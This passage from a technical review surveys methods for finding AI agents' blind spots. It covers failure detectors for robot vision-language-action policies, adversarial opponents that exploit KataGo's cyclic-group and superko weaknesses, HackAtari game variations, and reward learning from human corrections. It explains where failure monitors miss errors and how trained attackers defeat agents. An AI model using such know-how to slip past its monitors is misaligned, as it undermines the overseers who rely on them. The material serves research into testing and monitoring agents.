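The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a way to set error limits from held-out examples. Gu and colleagues score a held-out set of successful rollouts, take the average score at each step, and add a margin chosen so that a new successful rollout should stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability $1-\alpha$. This limits false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful rollouts, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any failures. The limit also depends on new rollouts resembling the held-out ones. They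 may not do so on unseen tasks, and false alarms exceeded the limit on three of the five benchmarks.

### What the score responds to

Gu and colleagues tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. They also tested a reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots, and π0-FAST on 13 tasks with a real robot arm. In each case they kept some tasks out of the detector's training.

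The table gives the *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to stored embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
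| Policy's least confident action token | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The distance method has no network to train. It checks whether an embedding lies closer to those from failed or successful rollouts, and it performs almost as well as SAFE. The policy's own confidence is nearly useless for detecting failures, which fits the 2018 observation that agents are confident in their mistakes. The simulation figures for confidence cover only the two VLAs that output tokens. Methods that sample ten actions and measure how much they differ did better than confidence but worse than SAFE on average.

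A detector can score well without detecting signs of failure. The LIBERO simulator stops when the robot succeeds and otherwise runs to a time limit, so run length alone would separate successes from failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore evaluated all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one. Recognising the task can also help, because some tasks are harder than others. On SimplerEnv's four tasks for one of the robots, the policy's success rate ranged from 40% to 80%. A detector that recognised only the task would reach an ROC-AUC of about 0.69 there.

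However, task difficulty can't fully explain the detectors' scores. Each SimplerEnv robot has only one unseen task, and SAFE-MLP still averaged 0.85 on those tasks. On the real robot, every task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so knowing the task didn't help predict the outcome.

Two other findings suggest what information the detector uses. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the warning must have come from the scene, the instruction or the actions the policy was planning. Later in a rollout, the embeddings reflect the failure itself. The embeddings of π0-FAST's failures shared a region because its commands became unstable and the arm swung out of view, and OpenVLA typically froze or shook. On the real robot, failures were more varied and their embeddings formed no common region, and every detector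 did poorly on unseen tasks.

The score therefore seems to combine a prediction of which situations are risky with detection of visible symptoms. Neither requires information about what the policy overlooked.

### Reading only the actions

In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector on a VLA's actions rather than its embeddings. They argue that the embeddings mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small detector trained on them learns the appearance of its training tasks and does badly on new ones.

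It relies on how VLAs replan. The policy plans $H$ actions, executes the first $k$, and then plans again, so the two plans overlap for $H-k$ steps. Let $a_{t+i\mid t}$ be the action planned at time $t$ for time $t+i$, and let $D$ be the number of values in one action. ActProbe computes

$$\mathrm{TCE}_t=\frac{1}{(H-k)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-k-1}\big\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-k}-a_{t+i\mid t}\big\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{ACM}_t=\lVert a_t\rVert,$$

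where $a_t$ is the whole chunk planned at time $t$. The temporal consistency error (TCE) is high when the policy keeps changing its plan. The action chunk magnitude (ACM) is high when the policy commands large movements, which are often oversized corrections. A small recurrent network combines the two numbers with the elapsed time and an embedding of the written instruction.

Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with SAFE on the same rollouts, using only the first quarter of each. On average across the four benchmarks that had both seen and unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC fell from 0.77 on seen tasks to 0.65 on unseen ones, while ActProbe's fell from 0.76 to 0.74.

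We would expect this gap if their argument were right, but it doesn't prove the argument. SAFE reads thousands of numbers per step and ActProbe reads three, and both were trained on 50 rollouts per task. Overfitting could produce the same gap even if the embedding separated scene and behaviour neatly. An experiment with up to 200 rollouts per task might have helped settle this, but it used only seen tasks.

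Another concern is that ActProbe receives the elapsed time. On OpenVLA's unseen LIBERO tasks, ActProbe's ROC-AUC was 0.73 in the first quarter and 0.99 over whole rollouts. Some of that rise is probably because failed rollouts last longer.

ActProbe, using a detector and threshold from simulation, correctly judged 11 of 24 attempts on a real humanoid robot, and SAFE-MLP correctly judged 5. The better of two fixed rules, always sounding the alarm or never sounding it, would have been correct at least 12 times.

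An action-only detector has a more basic limit in finding blind spots. If the probabilities of the agent's actions differ by at most $\delta$ between two states, the probability that an alarm based on one action goes off also differs by at most $\delta$. In the earlier example, the agent brakes with probability 0.109 for an ambulance and 0.10 for a white car. If the alarm goes off for 5% of white cars, it goes off for at most 5.9% of ambulances. Small differences can add up over a longer sequence of actions, but an agent that drives calmly past an ambulance gives the steady, moderate commands that ActProbe associates with success.

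Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe in reinforcement learning, fine-tuning a VLA with PPO and stopping attempts early when ActProbe predicted failure. Training reached the usual final success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions, although part of the reduction came from restarting immediately after successes. They had to retrain the detector at every PPO step because the policy kept changing. Any map of an agent's weak points is likely to go out of date too if the agent keeps training.

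### Finding the moment of failure

When a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the whole rollout gets the label "failure". SAFE and ActProbe apply this label to every step, including the successful grasp. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector that must infer which steps should have the label.

Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, also reads the VLA's embeddings through a recurrent network. Its main training loss compares a failed rollout $f$ with a successful one $g$:

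$$\max\Big(0,\ m-\max_t s^{f}_t+\max_t s^{g}_t\Big).$$

The main loss is zero once the highest score in the failed rollout exceeds the highest score in the successful one by a margin $m$. The high score can occur at any step, so ordinary early steps can keep low scores. Another loss treats the step where a failed rollout's score rises most sharply as the start of the failure, and trains the average score after that step to exceed the average before it. Training begins with the main loss alone because a sharp rise isn't meaningful until the scores are informative.

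To check the detector's timing, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 watch videos of the failures and mark the first irreversible mistake. Four people agreed with 91% of its choices. For OpenVLA, the detector placed the start of failure 42% of the way through a rollout on average, and GPT-5.2 placed it at 40%. For π0, the figures were 47% and 48%. The averages are close even though the detector had no timing labels, but they don't guarantee a match in each rollout.

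The ActProbe and Hide-and-Seek papers both use SAFE-MLP as a baseline on LIBERO-10. They report different measures, so compare only the two numbers within each row of this table. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged.

| New detector | Policy, unseen tasks | Measure | SAFE-MLP | New detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | OpenVLA | ROC-AUC, first quarter | 0.68 | 0.74 |
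| ActProbe | π0 | ROC-AUC, first quarter | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Hide-and-Seek | OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy | 78% | 83% |
| Hide-and-Seek | π0 | Balanced accuracy | 80% | 89% |

Both improve on SAFE-MLP, but we can't rank them from the table. Hide-and-Seek also reads embeddings and does well on new tasks, so a detector can generalise even when its embeddings mix scene with behaviour. On a real robot arm, Hide-and-Seek reached 91% and 97% balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE-MLP. Each figure comes from testing on one unseen task at a time, with 40 rollouts.

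The studies seem to disagree about SAFE's speed. Gu and colleagues found that SAFE-MLP often raised the alarm before a human annotator saw a failure. Park and colleagues found that it was late in three of four settings, in the worst case by 27% of the rollout's length. Some of the difference probably comes from how the studies defined failure. Gu and colleagues' annotators waited a few seconds before deciding that a robot was stuck, while Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to find the earliest mistake.

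Even a well-timed alarm marks when the failure becomes visible, which may be long after the policy missed something. In the Frozen T-Maze, an agent that slides onto the wrong route keeps acting as if it were on the right one. If its embeddings look like those of a successful run all the way to the wrong goal, the score is unlikely to rise. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are perceptual and that action embeddings may not fully capture them.

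### The most an embedding can reveal

Suppose that an encoder gives ambulances and white vans the same embedding $z$, and the agent drives past both. A detector that reads only $z$ has to score them alike, as a novelty alarm would, so the best it can do is report the average risk over the true states behind the embedding:

$$P(\text{failure}\mid z)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid z)\,A\big(s,\pi(z)\big).$$

If 5% of white vans are ambulances, this is $0.05\times 1+0.95\times 0=0.05$. Every white van gets a risk of 5%, including the ambulances, whose true risk is 100%.

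Of 1,000 white vans, 50 are ambulances. With a threshold below 5%, the detector raises an alarm for all 1,000, 950 of them false, and with a threshold above 5%, it misses all 50 ambulances. More training data or a larger detector wouldn't help.

The 5% figure is still useful. If driving past an ambulance is more than 20 times as bad as asking for help, the agent should ask about every white van. The 2018 classifier's warnings about bad fruit were useful in the same way.

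This kind of knowledge can also produce an excellent test score. Add 9,000 other vehicles that the agent handles correctly and that the detector scores below the vans. An ambulance then outranks all 9,000 of them and ties with 950 ordinary vans. Counting each tie as half, the ROC-AUC is

$$\frac{9000+0.5\times 950}{9950}\approx 0.95.$$

That is higher than any average in the SAFE table, even though the detector can't distinguish any ambulance from a van. All of its success comes from the link between ambulances and white vans. If the 50 ambulances were spread evenly over every kind of vehicle the agent can distinguish, the detector would give all 10,000 vehicles a risk of 0.5%, and its ROC-AUC would be 0.5.

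The detector's training data also have to include the failures. If 5% of white vans are ambulances and the labelled data contain 20 white vans, there is a 36% chance that none of them is an ambulance ($0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$). In that case, the detector will learn that white vans are safe.

A stricter limit on false alarms can make things worse by stopping the detector from flagging anything in the region where the blind spot lies. If each vehicle counts as one rollout, the ordinary vans make up 950 of the 9,950 successes, or 9.5%. If the designer allows false alarms on only 5% of successes, the threshold has to be above the vans' score, and the detector misses every ambulance. A 15% limit leaves room to flag all the vans.

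When the embeddings are close but not identical, the detector may pick up a faint signal that the policy's head does not use, because the detector has its own weights and trains on failures. In the earlier example, where the embeddings differ by 0.01, noise removes almost all of this advantage. Even a reading two standard deviations above the midpoint between the two vehicles' embeddings raises the probability of an ambulance only from 5% to about 7%.

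The limit depends on what the detector reads. A detector that reads earlier frames, an earlier layer, the raw image or a different sensor may still have the distinction in its input even if the policy's last embedding has lost it.

### Putting names to a policy's features

The detectors described so far output a single score, which doesn't explain why an alarm was raised. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to explain the alarms as well. Their method, MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of numbers, most of them zero.

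Each entry $\alpha_i\ge 0$ gives the strength of one *feature*, which has its own direction $u_i$ in the embedding space. The network rebuilds the embedding $x$ from the active features and trains on the loss

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i(x),$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. For OpenVLA, MIND turns vectors of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which only 40 to 50 are typically active at once. With so few active, each feature has a better chance of standing for one recognisable thing.

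Ahmed and colleagues start with a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closes next". For simulated runs, the simulator labels every frame. They name a feature after a concept if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and if the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. They keep the name only if both conditions also hold on new rollouts.

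This shows only a correlation, so for decisions they also force a feature to a high value while the robot runs. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In another VLA, π0.5, forcing on the feature for one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. A feature can therefore predict a decision very well and still make that decision less likely. They did not test the state concepts this way.

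During a rollout, MIND tracks whether each named feature is active, how active it has been recently, and how often it switches on and off. The basic alarm score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each feature. A language model then turns the largest contributions into a short note. For example, if "gripper closes next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the note reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

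MIND, which uses only named features, was almost as accurate as a monitor that read the full embeddings. On three sets of LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, MIND's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, and the other monitor's ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. These figures aren't comparable with SAFE's, because the tasks differ and most frames in OpenVLA's failed rollouts came after the failure had begun. On a real robot, MIND scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, but there were too few attempts to tell whether it did better than chance.

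The explanations were much weaker. The note gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a fixed rule applied to the same record identified 16 correctly. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the concept list, which doesn't cover the task stages that distinguish one type of failure from another.

MIND restores part of the job that the feature list did in the early methods. Like the mask in the Generative Error Model, it can only use concepts that somebody wrote down. The mask, however, marks features that the agent cannot perceive, while MIND reports features that are active. When a feature stays silent, the note says that the policy did not represent the concept, but there are several possible reasons for the silence:

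- The concept may be false. If the gripper missed the bowl, "bowl grasped" should be off.
- The feature may cover only some cases, since it needs to fire in just 5% of those where the concept is true.
- The information may be present in another form. On one real-robot task, features at the positions the researchers checked in the policy's vision-language part covered 14 concepts, but linear probes could read every concept on the list.

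For the ambulance, suppose the merge is complete and a feature fires for every white van. "Ambulance" is true for 5% of its firings, far below the required 90%, so the concept gets no feature. Someone who had put "ambulance" on the list would notice the gap and could check it with a probe, but anyone else would see a feature named "white van" and nothing suspicious.

### A missed grasp as a possible blind spot

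Many robot failures are not caused by merged states. Gu and colleagues' annotators saw nothing wrong with some failed rollouts until the last frame, probably because the robot was doing the task correctly but ran out of time. A detector that predicts such a failure is correct, but it has not found a blind spot.

Missed grasps are a better candidate. Gu and colleagues show OpenVLA and the π0 reproduction failing to pick up an object and then making the placing motion as if they were holding it. An empty gripper needs different actions from a full one. SAFE-LSTM raised an alarm in both cases, on tasks it had not trained on. It reads the same last-layer vectors that the policy uses to compute its actions, so those vectors probably contained some sign of the missed grasp, which would place the fault in the head rather than the encoder. But these are two selected examples, and SAFE-LSTM may have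 been responding to the odd placing motion that followed.

A steering experiment by Park and colleagues also suggests that policies leave useful information unused. They had π0 generate several action chunks at each decision and executed the one that Hide-and-Seek scored as least likely to fail. The success rate on held-out LIBERO tasks rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, with no change to the policy.

Ahmed and colleagues found a case where the representation may be the problem instead. On the real robot, features for "holding the lid" fired briefly in attempts where the hand never grasped the lid. They treat this as the main reason their notes confused two types of failure. It could also mean that the policy briefly represented an empty hand as holding the lid. To find out, someone would have to check whether the policy's next actions depended on those features.

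A more general check adapts the frozen-encoder test to rollout labels by training one detector on the policy's embeddings and another on the raw images or the simulator's true state. Both should receive only the steps before the failure becomes visible, so that neither can detect the failure from its symptoms. If only the second can separate failures from successes within a risky region, the embedding has probably lost information that matters.

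Park and colleagues also used a vision-language model to detect failures from the video. It reached 71% balanced accuracy, compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek. But the vision-language model was given a general question about each frame and had not been trained on the labelled rollouts, so its lower score doesn't show that the embeddings contain everything the video does.

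## Searching for situations that break trained game agents

A detector can learn only from failures that somebody has recorded. In games, researchers can produce new failures by training an opponent to beat the agent, or by changing the game and checking whether the agent still plays well. Neither method needs a feature list, and both use the game score instead of an overseer's labels.

### How a ring of stones gets captured

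In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board.

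A *cyclic group* is a group that forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. If the opponent surrounds the ring from outside, the ring runs out of liberties and dies. The owner can usually prevent this by capturing the stones inside first, which is easy because they have few liberties. Amateur players rarely get this wrong.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, misjudges some situations. KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes in the board and outputs promising moves and a probability of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, using the network to judge them. The size of the search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

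Wang and colleagues trained an opponent on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The opponent could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see the network's weights. The first opponent won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained again, and the second opponent discovered an attack on cyclic groups, in which it builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds the resulting ring.

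This opponent won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the opponent won 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent is a poor Go player, and a novice on the research team beat it. In a typical game that KataGo lost, its predicted chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

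Other programs share the fault. With no further training, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one in which the bot began with nine extra stones. Other people then used the same attack by hand on several more programs. Because so many separately trained programs share the fault, it probably comes from something their design or training has in common.

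### Three attempted repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the fault. KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions containing cyclic groups. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but opponents trained further against the new versions won again.

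The second repair repeated this cycle nine times. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest opponent, and then the opponent trained against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the opponent it had practised against. In the paper's main result, an opponent fine-tuned after the ninth round won 90% of games, though more search reduced this considerably. All nine opponents used cyclic groups but differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside, which make almost no difference to a human defender.

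The third repair changed the network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information from across the board takes many layers to arrive. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. One hypothesis is that the network passes a running count of liberties from stone to stone. On a ring, the count could circle back and include the same liberties twice, making the group look safer than it is.

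Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches and exchanges information between all of them in each layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top professionals. The original opponent had never played against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version did far better.

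| Version of the Go program | Visits per move | Games won by the strongest cyclic opponent trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-written positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 4,096 | 75% |
| Same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
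| Same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The opponents had different amounts of training, so the rising figures from 2023 to 2024 don't mean that KataGo got worse.

The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause, although a transformer can also learn a local method. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. Both sides of a self-play game have the same habits, so they may rarely reach positions where a ring is in danger, much as policy confounding kept maze agents from needing the signal. The transformer became more vulnerable as it became stronger, which fits this explanation. But the repaired versions of KataGo had trained on many endangered rings and still failed on slightly different ones, so a lack of examples can't be the only cause.

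### Does the network fail to represent the ring?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". This could mean that the network has no general concept of a ring that works for every size and shape. The repeated failures after training support this interpretation. It could also mean that the network represents positions with and without a ring in the same way, but some of the evidence contradicts this.

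Tseng and colleagues set up an 11-by-11 board with a cyclic position that Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate dropped to 1.7%. Black is winning in both positions, so a good player would evaluate them similarly. The program's error is the opposite of merging positions that should be evaluated differently.

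Wang and colleagues found a related difference inside the original KataGo when they compared its activations on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed those channels in a similar way to breaking the ring. The network therefore responds to something about the ring, although these channels might respond to a local pattern that happens to accompany it.

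These comparisons are between a ring and a broken ring, so they can't show whether the network distinguishes endangered rings from safe ones. A ring that must capture the inner stones immediately needs a different move from one with liberties to spare. If KataGo's outputs were nearly the same for such a pair, it would have the kind of blind spot that the unchanged-output test detects.

Search also makes these failures harder to diagnose. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the opponent can adapt to deeper search. Against a version of the opponent trained against much stronger search, KataGo made its decisive mistake about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 against an earlier version. In five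 positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it did not find a winning move even with a billion.

Search applies the network to later positions, where the danger may be obvious. An agent may therefore find the correct move after more search even if its network represents the original position poorly.

### The gift attack as a test

One of the opponents trained by Tseng and colleagues exploits a fault that doesn't involve cyclic groups. They started its training from an early version that had not yet learned to exploit them, and it won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits.

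In this *gift attack*, KataGo makes a move a human player would avoid, adding a stone where the opponent can capture it together with another one. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but this would restore the board to how it looked before the gift. The rule in force, *positional superko*, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board. Because KataGo can't recapture, the opponent brings a dead group back to life and wins.

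Another version of the rule, *situational superko*, forbids a repeated board only if the same player is to move. After the gift, the capture and the recapture, the board is the same as before but it is the other player's turn, so the recapture is legal. KataGo's network takes the rules in force as part of its input. A researcher can therefore change only the superko rule, keeping the stones and past moves the same, and compare the network's outputs.

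This tests the representation better than moving a stone does, because only one fact changes and that fact decides whether the recapture is legal. If the correct result changes but the predicted chance of winning stays the same, the network is not using the rule in a position where it affects the result. The observation contains the rule, so either the encoder loses the information or the head doesn't use it. If the prediction changes correctly, the network does use the rule, and the error has some other source.

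The test should compare predicted chances of winning as well as moves. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift gains nothing even without superko, so declining it is acceptable under both rules, and the two situations don't conflict in the sense defined earlier. A merge here is still a blind spot under the 2018 definition, because KataGo's actual move is unacceptable under one of the rules. An agent can lose games through a merge even when the same safe move would work in both situations.

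Shallow search is another possible cause. KataGo has an input that marks moves currently forbidden by superko, but when KataGo offers the gift, the recapture is still two moves away, so the input can't mark it yet. The network or the search has to predict the ban. The gift attack's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits, so looking further ahead helps.

### Simplified Atari games

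Researchers can also change the game instead of training an opponent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games made by altering the console's memory while a game is running. Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance, so a harder task is a less plausible explanation for a lower score.

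In Pong, for example, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball's height, so an agent can use the paddle's position instead of the ball's. Earlier work had found that agents do this. Relying on a correlation that happens to work in training is called *shortcut learning*. Maps of which pixels influence the agent didn't reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. HackAtari reveals it by freezing the computer's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent.

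Blüml and colleagues tested agents on the variations without further training, after the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The table gives scores before and after some of the changes. IMPALA is an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, computer's paddle freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
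| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

IMPALA coped best among the pixel-based agents, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games chosen for a comparison with people. Some changes helped, such as making the flying enemies in StarGunner stand still, which raised IMPALA's score from about 167,000 to 878,000.

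About 130 people took part in the comparison, each playing one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. The variations are therefore manageable for people. But the comparison exaggerates how much better people are than the agents at transferring what they already know, because people could learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, always after practising the original, while the agents could not learn during the test.

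Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. As expected, colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in score. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees over object properties, did best overall. They lost about 20% of their normalised score, and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. An agent can therefore receive the right features and still rely on the wrong ones. If a decision tree receives the ball's height but follows the opponent's paddle, the error does not come from an encoder losing information.

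### Errors that look like merges

Training an agent on the variation itself helps explain a drop in performance. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the collection, included this control for PPO.

| Variation | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variation | Trained and tested on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, computer's paddle freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
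| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, the same kind of agent can master the variation, so the drop comes from what it learned in the original game. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO scored zero even after training on the easier version. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never received a reward for reaching the end of the level. In the original Kangaroo, an agent can earn points by punching monkeys, but the variation removes them. An agent that never learned to climb to the top will score zero there, no matter how well it represents the screen.

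The red boxer case is the opposite of a blind spot. The correct action doesn't depend on the boxer's colour, so an agent that plays well in white and badly in red is separating situations that it should treat alike. This is probably because the network never saw a red player in training. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish this failure from a blind spot.

Further measurements can decide between the possible causes:

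| Possible cause | Measurement | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow search | Give the same network more search | The error disappears |
| Skill never learned | Train the same kind of agent on the changed game | It fails there too |
| Unfamiliar input | Make the same visual change where the correct action stays the same | The agent's action changes anyway |
| Feature present but unused | Train a new head on the frozen encoder | The new head acts correctly |
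| States merged by the encoder | Change only the decisive fact, then train a new head | The old output barely changes, and the new head fails |

More than one cause can be at work, so a correct move after deeper search doesn't clear the encoder.

In Pong, the right action depends mainly on the ball's height. HackAtari already edits the game's memory, so a researcher could use it to move the ball without moving either paddle. If the agent's action doesn't change, it is ignoring the ball in that situation. Training a new head on the variation with the encoder frozen would then show whether the encoder's output still contains the ball's height. Retraining the whole agent, as Delfosse and colleagues did, can't show this because it also changes the encoder.

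In Go, the pair should be an endangered ring and a safe ring that require different moves. Researchers could also test whether KataGo relies on the layer-26 channels by replacing their activations with those from the matching position without a ring. If this corrects the evaluation, those channels contribute to the error. To rule out unfamiliar input as the cause, researchers would need to repeat these tests on ring positions from KataGo's own practice games.

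### When a search finds nothing

KataGo had been public for years, and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these faults before. They could easily have missed the cyclic attack themselves, because the opponent they trained made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked when KataGo used strong search.

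A repaired agent can also look safe when it isn't. After KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack to the training games, the opponent using that attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version. If the games are independent, its true win rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but only for that opponent at that level of search. The strongest earlier cyclic opponent's win rate had also dropped to 3%, but a new cyclic opponent won 75% of its games against the same version.

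An attack can fail even against a network that has the fault it exploits. The gift opponent won no games against the 2022 KataGo, even when KataGo used only 4 visits. But when KataGo's developer tested older networks on board positions from the attack, the networks misjudged those positions too. The opponent had learned to steer one particular version into these positions, and the same strategy did not lead the older version into them.

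The amount of effort behind a failed search also matters. One newly trained opponent stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits against the version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of repair. Another opponent, trained alongside the repairs with about five times as much computing, won 59% of its games. An auditor who had tried only the first opponent would have thought the repairs had nearly worked.

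## Robot reward models tested by human corrections and recorded runs

KataGo trained on the results of its games, and the Atari agents trained on the game score. A kitchen robot has no such score, so it often has to learn its reward from people. If the learned reward treats two outcomes as the same when people judge them differently, the robot can maximise it perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

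People can teach a robot a reward through demonstrations, corrections (here, pushes on the moving arm), or *comparisons* (picking the better of two attempts). The robot then looks for a reward that would explain the person's behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

Many of these robots describe a path $\xi$ by a short list of features, added up along the path to give $\Phi(\xi)$. The path's cost, or negative reward, is $\theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$, and learning changes only the weights $\theta$. Suppose a robot carrying coffee across a table has two features, the height of its hand and the tilt of the cup. A path over a laptop then has the same cost as a path beside it at the same height and tilt, whatever the weights are. The robot therefore can't learn to prefer the path beside the laptop, however often its owner pushes the arm away from the laptop.

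### When no reward explains a push

The pushes can also teach the robot something false. A sideways push usually moves the arm down slightly too, so a robot with a feature for height but none for laptops may learn that its owner wants the arm lower. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the robot first check whether the push makes sense as a way to change any feature it has.

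They model the person as *noisily rational*, which means that better pushes are more likely but not certain:

$$P(u\mid\beta,\theta)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\beta\big(\theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi_u)+\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2\big)\Big).$$

Here $\xi_u$ is the path that results from push $u$, $\lVert u\rVert^2$ measures the person's effort, and $\lambda$ sets how much effort matters. When $\beta$ is 0 the person pushes at random, and when it is very large they nearly always choose the best push. Earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it. If the person looks almost random under every $\theta$, the robot's features are probably missing something the person cares about. With the Generative Error Model, an overseer also weighed noise against blindness, but to diagnose an agent. Here the robot uses the person's apparent noise to diagnose itself, without direct access to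 the person's representation.

Checking every $\theta$ would take too long while the arm is moving, so they use a shortcut. The robot computes $u^{*}$, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^{*}\rVert^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push. Someone who wanted to change a known feature would have wasted little effort, which makes $\hat\beta$ large.

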